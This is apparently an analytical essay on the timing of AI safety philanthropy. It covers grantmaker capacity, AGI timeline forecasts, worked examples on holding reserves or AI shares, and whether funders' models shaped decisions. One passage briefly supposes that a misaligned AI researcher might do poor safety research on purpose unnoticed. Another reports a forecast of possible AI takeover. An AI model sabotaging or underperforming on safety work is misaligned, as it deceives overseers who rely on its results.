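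The field also needs people who can place the money. Hazell (2026) estimated in March, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If 60 people had to place an extra $1.9 billion a year, each would handle about $32 million more. Training grantmakers and enlarging good organisations now would let the field use later money better.

But if the new donors don't appear, the groups that expanded in anticipation of their money will have to lay off staff. Funders also can't always spend faster. Coefficient's staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they closed a call for proposals to free up time for recruiting founders, although they would have preferred to do both. A funder this short of staff time ends up with a reserve even if it would rather spend the money.

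The most urgent argument comes from AI timelines. METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic led several forecasters to expect AGI sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

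These forecasts can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. They were sensible to revise their views on new evidence, but a donor who spends everything because of the November forecast can't get the money back if the next revision is in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz's round-up also has a section on the many sceptics.

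Very short timelines also weaken the argument about growth. If AGI is only a year away, a new training programme will barely have produced its first researchers by then. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results in time. He wants them to press AI companies and California's government to slow or pause development within six to twelve months. A funder who agrees with him should change what it funds as well as how fast it spends. Building organisations for the donors of 2028 implicitly assumes longer timelines.

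### The case for a reserve

Money may soon buy much more research than it does today. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly speed up AI research.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher costs $250,000 a year, so $1 million buys four years of work. Two years later, an AI system can do a year of equally good work for $50,000, including computing power and human supervision, so the same $1 million buys 20 years of work. Even if there is a 50% chance that the money comes too late to help, waiting gives an expected 10 years of useful work, compared with four from spending immediately.

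The example depends on whether outsiders can buy that labour. AI companies may keep their strongest models for their own use, or computing power may become much more expensive when everyone wants it. Donors would also need people who can set the tasks and check the results, and training them takes time. Lifland and colleagues raise the worse problem that companies are not on track to align such an AI researcher. A misaligned system might do poor safety research on purpose, and the people relying on it might not notice.

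The outcome may also be settled very soon after AI becomes good enough to do the work. Cook and Corlouer's model has an optional "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, after which money is assumed to do much less for research, whereas the argument for AI labour assumes that it does much more. Whichever assumption is right, a donor who saves to pay for AI labour should choose the recipients and agree the terms in advance, since an ordinary grant process could take up most of the time available.

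A second reason to keep a reserve is that funders will later know more about what is needed. In his own plan, for example, Jurkovic recommends lobbying Congress or the White House only if an incident about ten times as severe as the July attack on Hugging Face happens in the next six months. Nobody can usefully spend that campaign's full budget today, but someone would need the money within days of such an incident. This justifies only a fairly small reserve, because a lobbying campaign costs far less than funding a whole field of research. For most other work, funders learn what is needed by making grants and seeing the results, so holding back slows their learning.

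The third reason is that a fall in AI shares could cut funding from many donors at once, as FTX's collapse did in 2022. A reserve protects against this only if the donor keeps it in assets that won't fall too.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. A funder leaves $1 in AI shares for two years instead of spending it. With a probability of 0.9 the money grows 25% a year, to $1.56. With a probability of 0.1 it falls 80%, to $0.20. Its expected value is:

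0.9 × 1.56 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 1.43

If there is also a 30% chance, whether shares rise or fall, that the money comes too late, the expected useful value is 0.7 × 1.43, or about 1.0. Waiting therefore only breaks even, unless a dollar achieves more in two years than it does now.

Lifland and colleagues put the probability of full automation of white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If that event would make saved money useless, the funder should use at least 35% instead of 30%. At 35%, a later dollar would have to do 1.08 times as much good as a dollar today, and at 65%, about twice as much. MacAskill and Taylor's argument about AI labour could justify a factor of two, but the funder would need some confidence that it could buy the labour in time.

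AI shares would probably rise most if AI advanced very quickly, which is also when saved money is most likely to come too late. The example so far has treated the share price and the arrival of AGI as unrelated. The table keeps the overall expected value at $1.43 and the chance of being too late at 30%, but assumes that money comes too late only in a boom.

| Case | Probability | Value of $1 after two years | Contribution to useful value |
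|---|---|---|---|
| AI booms and the money comes too late | 30% | $2.50 | 0 |
| Shares rise slowly and there is still time | 60% | $1.09 | 0.66 |
| Shares crash and there is still time | 10% | $0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total | 100% | $1.43 on average | 0.68 |

The useful value falls from about 1.0 to 0.68, although the investment has the same average return, because $0.75 of the expected $1.43 comes in the case where money can't help. A later dollar would now have to do almost 1.5 times as much good for waiting to break even.

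But if AI labour makes money more useful during a boom, and there is enough time to spend it, AI shares pay out when money does the most good. If the boom in the table left time to spend even half of the money, the useful value would rise to about 1.05. A donor can therefore defend holding AI shares for an intelligence explosion, but only with a plan to spend the money while the explosion is under way.

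### How grantmakers judged the risk of a crash

In October 2026, Austin Chen, co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, wrote a list of questions for an AI safety strategy summit and collected comments from about five people. He published the questions as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) on 26 November, a week after Anthropic's listing, for an online discussion called Funding Strategy Week. The first question was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years.

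One commenter, who described themselves as generally quite bullish on AI, reported that Claude had answered 10% and said they would have guessed higher, if anything. Another suggested asking AI systems for a proper forecast, saying they had become better than people at forecasting. These are quick opinions from a few people, so they only weakly support the 0.1 in the worked example.

An 80% fall has a precedent. Baker (2026) points out in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that the Nasdaq lost almost 80% of its value after the 1990s internet bubble. The S&P 500, a much broader index, lost about 50%, so in a similar crash, moving from AI shares to ordinary shares would give only partial protection.

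Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and people at AI companies obviously were. The only specific figure for Good Ventures comes from a hostile critic, Bass (2026), who claims that the foundation holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, that they make up most of its portfolio, and that they were worth $500 million in early 2025. The claim is unconfirmed, though it would fit Coefficient's remark that some of the assets behind its expected funding are very volatile. If the claim is correct, an 80% fall would leave about $1.5 billion, three times the value in early 2025. The danger would come from promises Good Ventures made while the shares were at their peak.

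The commenters disagreed about how much a crash would matter. One thought a crash might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. TNW takes nearly the opposite view, that a crash would cut the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew stronger.

A fall in the shares matters less if it happens because AI has stopped improving, since the field then has more time and can manage with less money each year. But a company can also lose its value while AI keeps advancing. Chen gave the example of the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot. Baker describes how China's index of AI and technology shares fell 40% even as Chinese AI was gaining world market share. A safety funder holding those shares would have lost money without gaining any time.

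Whether a cash reserve is worthwhile can depend on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose the funder in the worked example sells its AI shares and earns 4% a year on cash, so that $1 becomes $1.08 in every case. Suppose also that a crash cuts the whole field's funding by 80%. With logarithmic returns, the last dollar spent then does five times as much good as it did before the crash.

| Case | AI shares | Cash |
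|---|---|---|
| Boom, too late (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| Slow rise (60%) | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Crash (10%) | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.76 | 1.19 |

On these assumptions, a dollar held in cash does 19% more good than a dollar spent now, while a dollar left in AI shares does 24% less. If a crash also halves the need for safety work, as the more relaxed commenter might expect, a dollar held in cash does 8% less good than one spent now, and the funder should spend the money. It does 14% less good if the need stays the same but new donors double the field's funding in the middle case. The factor of five also applies only to the first dollars of a reserve, since a large reserve would replace much of the missing money. The example supports holding a modest amount of cash, but not a large amount of AI shares that a funder calls a reserve.

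A funder can get much of this protection without slowing its grants. If it promises a research group $30 million over three years and pays $10 million immediately, it can sell enough shares on the same day to cover the other $20 million. The group will then get the rest of its money even if the market crashes in the second year. The funder gives up any later gains on those shares, but it had already promised the $20 million to the group.

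## Did the models inform the decisions or justify them afterwards?

Open Philanthropy cited its own modelling when it raised its support for GiveWell in 2021, and again in 2022 when it gave less than it had planned. Coefficient Giving did the same when it committed $1 billion in 2026. It gave other reasons for the growth in AI safety grants. These citations don't prove that the models changed any decisions, since people also cite models that agree with what they have already decided. Models may also have influenced the AI safety grants without being cited, because a funder can keep its models private.

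### Four possibilities

Suppose a funder spends 4% of its capital a year, its staff build a timing model that gives 8% as the best rate, and the funder moves to 8%. There are at least four possible explanations for the change.

One possibility is direct influence, where the model's output changed the decision. In that case, if the output had been 3%, the funder would have stayed at 4% or slowed down. We would also expect the output to come before the decision, the new rate to be close to the output, and the funder to sometimes do things it had not wanted to do.

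A model influences a decision indirectly when it changes which considerations people weigh, even though nobody adopts the spending rate it recommended. For example, a funder might start to ask how quickly returns diminish, then choose a rate by judgement. If this happened, the model's ideas should appear in the funder's explanations after the model came out, but not in earlier ones.

If the funder was rationalising, it had already chosen 8% and cited the model afterwards. If the model had recommended 3%, the funder would have cited something else. We would therefore expect the funder to mention models mainly when they agree with it, give few details that outsiders can check, and explain away awkward results.

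The last possibility is that a common cause, such as news that the funder's shares had doubled in value, changed both the model's inputs and the funder's mind. The funder would then have done much the same without the model. If so, decisions should follow the news closely, and funders without models should change their spending at about the same time.

More than one of these can be true of the same decision. For example, a funder may decide to spend more because of news about wealth, then use a model to determine how much more.

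### Five tests

Five questions help to tell the possibilities apart:

- Did the model exist before the decision?
- Did the funder cite it?
- Does the amount match the model's result?
- Did the funder ever follow a result it didn't like?
- What does the funder say it would otherwise have done?

The strongest evidence that a model directly influenced a funder is that the funder followed a result it didn't welcome, because rationalisation can't explain that. A spending rate that matches a model's recommendation is much weaker evidence than it seems. Published recommendations range from 0.83% a year in Trammell's slower case to 35% in Cook and Corlouer's fastest, so almost any rate matches one of them.

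| Decision | Model first? | Cited? | Numbers match? | Unwelcome result followed? | Stated alternative | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster spending, 2021 and 2022 | Yes | Yes, for GiveWell | Outsiders can't check | Unclear | About 10% of all giving for GiveWell | Common cause, with some influence in global health |
| Future Fund's targets, 2022 | Yes | Not at the launch | Range too wide to tell | Unknown | Unknown | Common cause |
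| Global health cut, July 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a wide range | Partly | $500 million, if assets had held up | Common cause for the cut, some influence on its size |
| Longtermist reset, January 2023 | Yes | Only the payout formula | No | No | None given | Informal judgement |
| AI safety increase, 2024 to 2026 | Yes | No | Perhaps | Unknown | Most of the same work, even with long timelines | Common cause |
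| $1 billion for GiveWell, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, without figures | Roughly | No | $175 million | Common cause for the increase, probable influence on its size |

### The best case for real influence

The best example of a model coming before a decision and informing it is from November 2021. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* reported that the best spending rate in Open Philanthropy's simulation, about 9% a year, was significantly faster than it had been spending the money meant for GiveWell's charities. Its staff concluded that this implied a lower bar for funding. A week later, Open Philanthropy listed this more thorough analysis among its reasons for giving GiveWell more.

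The simulation also gave the staff reason to doubt that donors do more good by waiting, even though the saved money earns a return. Good opportunities become scarcer as the world improves. A donor who must spend everything within a lifetime also has to spend the saved money at a higher yearly rate later, when each dollar will do less. This is probably the clearest case of indirect influence, since someone could accept the argument and still distrust the 9%.

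Open Philanthropy had planned to direct roughly 10% of its eventual giving to charities like those GiveWell recommends. The staff also came to expect that this share would end up modestly higher, because returns diminish more slowly for bed nets than for research. As a funder gets richer, a larger share of its money should therefore go to bed nets.

The simulation's own contribution to the 20% cut in the bar is harder to judge. The staff thought expected future funding for GiveWell had doubled since 2019. With their η of 0.375, a doubling lowers the value of the last dollar by 23%, slightly more than the whole cut. GiveWell's success in finding new programmes pushed the bar back up a little. A funder could therefore have reached about the same bar from this calculation alone, without the simulation. The reasoning is also partly circular, because the expected funding included Open Philanthropy's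 own planned increase.

Much of the rest was new information about wealth. Share prices had risen, and the staff expected more money from other donors, partly because of the cryptocurrency boom. Even under the old 10% rule, GiveWell would have received more as the assets grew.

The case that models influenced decisions in 2021 and 2022 is much weaker outside global health. MacAskill's argument for faster giving depended on how much money there was, and it would have been just as strong without its footnote on Trammell's model.

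### The July 2022 cut

Without a model, Open Philanthropy might have cut its planned $500 million for GiveWell by 40%, in line with the fall in its assets. That would have left $300 million, which is also within the model's range of $250 million to $450 million. The model therefore doesn't explain why GiveWell received $50 million more than that.

The staff also corrected the model's output by hand, before they settled on a range, to allow for limits on how fast spending could grow. According to Open Philanthropy, the model treated all global health grants as one pool that could grow at any speed. In reality, a funder that wanted to quadruple its spending within a year would have to lower its bar much further than one that took a decade.

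The model probably had more effect on how carefully Open Philanthropy tried to choose an amount within the range. In the model, missing the best amount by $100 million did little harm, so Open Philanthropy could commit to the middle of the range before it knew how much other donors would give. It wanted to commit early so that those donors wouldn't worry that their gifts would lead it to give less.

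Open Philanthropy did not want the cut, but the fall in share prices had made some cut necessary, so this is only weak evidence that it would follow a model against its wishes. It also presented the reduced amount as a $50 million increase over 2021.

### The best case for rationalisation

The $1 billion for GiveWell in July 2026 looks the most like rationalisation of all the decisions. Coefficient Giving cited its modelling but published no rate, inputs or range, and Good Ventures had wanted to spend faster for years. Coefficient also described GiveWell as an easy way to place a large part of its "target spending", which suggests it may have chosen a total first and then looked for places to spend it.

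The gift is close to the $1.1 billion that the published η implies for a bar of 1,000x, but the implied amount is very sensitive to the bar. A bar of 1,200x would have given about $680 million, and 900x almost $1.5 billion. Coefficient has said its bars and estimates are very rough, so its staff could have justified any amount in that range by moving the bar slightly.

Open Philanthropy had also discounted an inconvenient result before, when its staff suspected that the 2021 simulation's early peak in spending was a flaw. They may well have been right, but a funder that can accept the 9% and reject the decline has a lot of freedom to choose which results to follow.

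Still, the events of the previous December count against pure rationalisation. Good Ventures already wanted to give faster then, but Coefficient Giving lowered the bar by only about 5%. If Good Ventures' wishes had been enough, the bar should have dropped sharply. Coefficient Giving halved it seven months later, when it expected much more money from Good Ventures and others. It also said that it now deferred more to Good Ventures' wish to spend faster, which a funder using the model only to justify its decision would have had reason to leave out.

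Coefficient had also acted on unwelcome calculations that December. When the two organisations assessed each other's grants, Coefficient valued its own roughly three times as highly as GiveWell did, compared with 1.27 times in 2022. Coefficient gave both views equal weight, which made its own work look worse and was one of the main reasons it gave GiveWell more. It aimed to be slightly more generous than its calculations suggested, because it thought it was probably biased towards its own grants. This shows that calculations can move large sums in this part of Coefficient, but not that a timing model had the same influence, because these calculations compared grants made at about the same time.

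The most plausible account is that Coefficient increased the gift because it expected new money, and that its returns curve made the increase much larger. Without the curve, a funder expecting three times as much money might have tripled the gift to about $525 million.

### Karnofsky on formal estimates

The most direct testimony about longtermist grants is in a note Karnofsky added to *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. The note compares two ways to set a funding bar.

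To set a value-based bar, a funder estimates how much each grant, including the unknown grants of future years, would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe per dollar. It then funds every grant that is better than the weakest one it would otherwise ever make. Open Philanthropy instead got a budget-based bar by ranking its past grants, and that kind of bar depends on how much the funder has decided to spend.

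In a hypothetical example, staff think that a $10 million grant would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and that the weakest grant they will ever make would do half as much for the same money. Under a value-based bar, they should make today's grant. If they have underestimated the future grant by a factor of three, though, they should save the money, and that is an easy mistake to make about a grant nobody has proposed yet. A budget-based bar needs only a ranking of existing proposals. But the funder has to choose the spending rate separately, so the bar can't show whether that rate is too low.

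Karnofsky thought a value-based bar was better in theory. He had tried to make the estimates it required and had seen several other attempts, but they "haven't produced action recommendations that I believe/understand enough to deviate from" what his informal methods recommended. He did not think the formal approach was hopeless, but he thought doing it well enough to affect decisions would take much more time than anyone had spent on it. For the time being, he preferred to spend that time finding and evaluating grants.

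By this standard, a formal estimate changes a decision only if it disagrees with informal judgement and people trust it more than that judgement. No estimate had met the standard by January 2023. Karnofsky's note therefore nearly rules out the possibility that this kind of estimate directly influenced the reset.

But he was writing only about attempts to compare the value of today's grants with that of unknown later ones, and did not say he had rejected every timing model. In the same post he used the payout formula to work out what Open Philanthropy could spend over 20 to 50 years, and his colleagues were using a simulation for global health. Models like Cook and Corlouer's calculate a schedule from assumptions about how returns diminish across a whole field, so they don't need a value for each grant. Karnofsky might have distrusted those assumptions for similar reasons, but he didn't say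 so in the note.

One of the attempts Karnofsky had in mind may have been by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *AMA*, an online question session, Cotra (2021) said she was trying to work out how much risk reduction the "last long-termist dollar" would buy, which a funder needs to know to set a value-based bar. Karnofsky named no projects, so the connection is a guess, but Cotra's remark confirms that Open Philanthropy worked on the problem privately at least two years before the reset.

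Karnofsky doesn't seem to have used a model to justify the reset afterwards either. He called the reset "a very messy, pragmatic exercise". If he had wanted a model to defend a spending rate of about 4%, he could have cited the 2.4% in Trammell's more urgent case, which MacAskill had already told many of the same readers about.

Even so, his informal rule amounts to a rough spending schedule. Suppose longtermist spending starts at 4% of capital a year and doubles over three years, while the rest of the money earns 5% a year. After three years, the capital is almost unchanged and the funder is spending 8% of it a year, enough to use it up in about 20 years. This calculation doesn't use a date for AGI. Karnofsky considered AI timelines separately when readers raised them, and decided by judgement that they didn't justify a faster pace.

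### Faster AI safety spending without a cited model

Coefficient Giving's September 2026 statement on its AI safety grants cites no timing model. But the published models contain a counterpart to each of its reasons for speeding up: shorter AI timelines, possible new donors and the time organisations need to grow.

The overlap could reflect indirect influence, but the ideas are older than the paper. In early 2021, Cotra replied to a reader who suspected that moving the median date of transformative AI from 2050 to 2032 would change few people's decisions. Cotra thought the difference would matter for Open Philanthropy's priorities, and said that colleagues were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines. Open Philanthropy therefore already knew that AI timelines matter before the paper appeared in October 2022. Grantmakers who have watched a small organisation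 try to hire also know that growth takes time.

Coefficient's spending rate may now be within the range that Cook and Corlouer recommended. If Good Ventures had $10 billion to $20 billion and intended 30% to 50% of it for longtermist work, $1 billion a year for AI safety would be 10% to 33% of the longtermist capital. Both the capital and the share are guesses, and the recommended range is nearly as wide, so any overlap is very weak evidence of influence.

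In 2025, Coefficient closed the team that studied priorities among global catastrophic risks, which also suggests that formal models had a small role. In a forum thread that Gooen started, the team's former head explained that the grantmaking teams knew their own fields better than this separate team did, whereas researchers in global health could achieve more by reading new literature and building quantitative models. Coefficient's leaders also felt that the team was not on track to answer their most important questions about strategy. The team had mostly supported other teams' projects and worked on ways to evaluate grants, so its closure doesn't show that Coefficient had tried a timing model for AI and given up on it. But AI safety commitments doubled that same year, which would be odd if the growth had depended on the team's calculations.

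AI progress best explains the increase. It both shortened people's timelines and made AI shares more valuable, which led grantmakers to expect more money. Coefficient Giving's Oehlsen also thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long, so better opportunities and more staff might have produced much of the growth anyway.

### The published AI models were mostly ignored

The models could have informed or justified funders' decisions only if funders paid attention to them. There is little sign that the largest funder paid attention to the published models of AI safety spending. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer recommended spending at least 5% a year. Three months later, Open Philanthropy set its ambitions lower, at about 4%, in a post that doesn't mention their paper. Karnofsky answered readers who argued for faster spending, but he did not discuss a model.

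Coefficient's later admission that it had been slow to increase its technical safety grants fits Cook and Corlouer's advice. But the admission came more than two years after their paper, and Coefficient gave progress in AI as its reason.

Funders had good reasons not to follow the paper's numbers, including FTX's collapse and the errors Trammell found. Cook later said the paper modelled the question crudely. He guesses that money probably won't be useful after superintelligence, so donors should give more aggressively. The same assumption about money contributes most to the paper's high rates, and a funder who shares it hardly needs the rest of the model.

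Cotra's account of how people disagree about AI timelines suggests another obstacle. Someone may know that their estimate is too cautious in one place and too bold in another, and believe that the errors roughly cancel out. Adopting a better model of only one part could then make their overall estimate worse. Cotra thought most large, lasting disagreements come from different intuitions about how much weight to give each consideration, and that these intuitions change slowly, even through long conversations. A grantmaker whose intuitions differed from Cook and Corlouer's could change the inputs until the model's output matched their own view.

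### What donors and former Future Fund staff have said

Tuna and Moskovitz's best-documented contributions to timing are their goal of giving away nearly everything in their lifetimes and Good Ventures' preference for spending faster. The lifetime goal came before the 2021 simulation, and Open Philanthropy's staff gave the simulation a horizon of about 50 years to meet that goal. They could use it to work out how to spread money over those years, but not whether 50 years was too long.

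Tallinn had "no plan" for short AI timelines. His minimum followed the price of ether, so his spending could increase in a cryptocurrency boom without any timing model, as the common-cause explanation predicts.

Some of the Future Fund's team knew the theoretical work on timing, so that work could have indirectly influenced the fund's targets. But the fund had a great deal of new money, which is enough to explain why it wanted to spend quickly.

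MacAskill has since discussed timing more generally. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes him on three uses of money: ordinary donations, investment for larger donations in the next few years, and spending now so that donors can give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. Cook and Corlouer's second model also separates direct work from building capacity, but before it came out, MacAskill had already argued for building the capacity to spend. His later remarks don't show how the Future Fund chose $100 million or $1 billion.

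### How much silence proves

Coefficient has models that outsiders haven't seen, since it never published the code for the simulation it cited. In 2025, Claire Zabel also started a team there that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. That team could have produced a recommended spending rate that reached Oehlsen without appearing in any announcement.

A funder's silence about models is therefore stronger evidence that it didn't use one if it usually mentions the models it uses. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model shaped a decision, and that the funder never cites a model it didn't use. If the funder mentions the models it uses 90% of the time, silence lowers the chance to 9%. If it mentions them only 30% of the time, silence lowers the chance only to 41%.

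Global health gives a rough idea of how often a funder mentions a timing model that shaped its decision. Open Philanthropy or Coefficient cited its timing work for three of the five decisions about GiveWell's money between November 2021 and July 2026, but not for the October 2023 decision, when the bar roughly doubled, or the small change of December 2025. If the model shaped all five, the funder mentioned it 60% of the time. At that rate, silence about a decision would lower the chance that a model shaped it from, say, 50% to 29%. The true rate for AI safety is probably lower than 60%, because the GiveWell posts explain one large allocation so that other donors can plan around it, while the September 2026 statement on AI safety is partly an appeal for founders and job applicants, who have little use for a model.

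The lack of any public mention of a model is only modest evidence that no private model informed the AI safety increase. The record is clearer for the January 2023 reset, because Karnofsky described how he set the bar and why he didn't rely on formal estimates. The Future Fund wrote its launch post to attract applications, so the post can't show what staff had calculated beforehand.

Coefficient could settle much of this without revealing anything about individual grants by publishing the date of each model run, the recommended spending rate, and the rate staff had planned before they saw the result. If the plans moved toward the results even when the donors' wealth and AI timelines had barely changed, that would be good evidence that the models influenced them.
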